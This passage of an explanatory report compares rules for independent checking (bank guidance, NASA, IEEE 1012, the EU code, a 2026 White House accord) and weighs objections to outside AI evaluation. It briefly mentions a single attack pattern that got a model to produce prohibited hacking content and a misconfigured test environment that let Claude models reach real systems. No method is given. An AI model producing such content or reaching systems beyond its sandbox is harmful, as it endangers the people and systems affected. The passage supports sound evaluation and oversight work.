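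OpenAI's guidance on measurement is good, although it comes from a company that evaluators test. OpenAI also wants evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable for measuring what OpenAI's customers can do, but outsiders will probably also want a harness they control. The larger gap is that OpenAI doesn't address who pays the evaluator or who decides what to publish, and doesn't ask for a separately written scorer.

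### Rules that require independent checking

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance, SR 11-7, which said that the people who validate a model should generally not be those who built or use it, and should have no stake in the outcome. Many discussions of AI auditing still cite SR 11-7, but the regulators rescinded it on 17 April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports.

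The banking regulators' new guidance on model risk management still emphasises "effective independent challenge", according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). But it sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism, according to a regulator quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says that the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a language model that advises customers.

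The 2022 version of NASA's software assurance standard is much stricter. For selected critical projects, NASA requires *independent verification and validation*, in which a separate team analyses and tests the software. Its members must not belong to the organisation developing the system or have worked on the system themselves. They choose what to examine and how, and somebody outside the development organisation controls their budget. The team can still be part of NASA, so independence here depends on who manages and funds the team rather than on its members having a different employer.

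NASA's definition does not require separate tools, but IEEE 1012, a general engineering standard for verification, describes checkers who use their own test and analysis tools and separately test any they have to share. This would reduce the failures that two metrics share when they call the same library.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate any of their models that pose systemic risks, as well as testing the models themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

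| Rule | Separate people | Separate tools | Separate funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2026) | Encouraged, not enforceable | Not required | Not required |
| NASA standard (2022) | Required for selected projects | Not required | Required for selected projects |
| EU code (2025) | Required of signatories, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an even vaguer commitment, an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence means. A firm could therefore help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter definitions, but the objection is sound.

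### The case against outside evaluation

The simplest objection is cost, most of which comes from people's time rather than encryption. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google system for confidential AI processing, excluding the underlying enclave platform. Later evaluators can reuse much of this work if the software's checksum hasn't changed. Desai argues that requirements should match the risk so that smaller developers can afford them.

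Keeping a test private also hides its mistakes from the developer. If the answer key is wrong, the developer may see a lower score and have no way to find out why. A second outside organisation could check the answer key without showing it to the developer, and the evaluator could publish old questions when it replaces them.

Outsiders may also know too little about the model to test it well. They can choose a poor harness and underestimate what the model can do. Developers can share advice on getting the best from a model, as OpenAI now does, and evaluators can report results both with and without that advice. Outsiders can also make security mistakes. A third party's misconfigured environment let Claude models reach real computer systems. But outsiders also find things developers need to know. AISI's specialists found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited hacking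 content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

Limited access is harder to overcome. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators need to do more than ask a model questions. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave where evaluators can measure a model's internal signals without seeing its raw weights, with a controlled exit that limits what they can take out. Pour Demain's test suggests that this can work for a very large model with tolerable overhead, but it does not give developers a reason to agree to it.

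Evaluators who need a developer's permission also have a reason to please that developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman says that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Longer disclosure periods and stricter bans would easily close most of these gaps.

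An outside evaluator who publishes a bad result may not get to test the developer's next model. Disclosing this pressure doesn't help, because everyone involved already knows about it. The pressure favours the developer, so a favourable outside report deserves somewhat less weight than an unfavourable one. NASA's rule on budgets removes a similar pressure by taking the evaluation budget out of the developers' control. For AI, a regulator or a binding contract could guarantee the evaluator access to several future models before it has tested the first.
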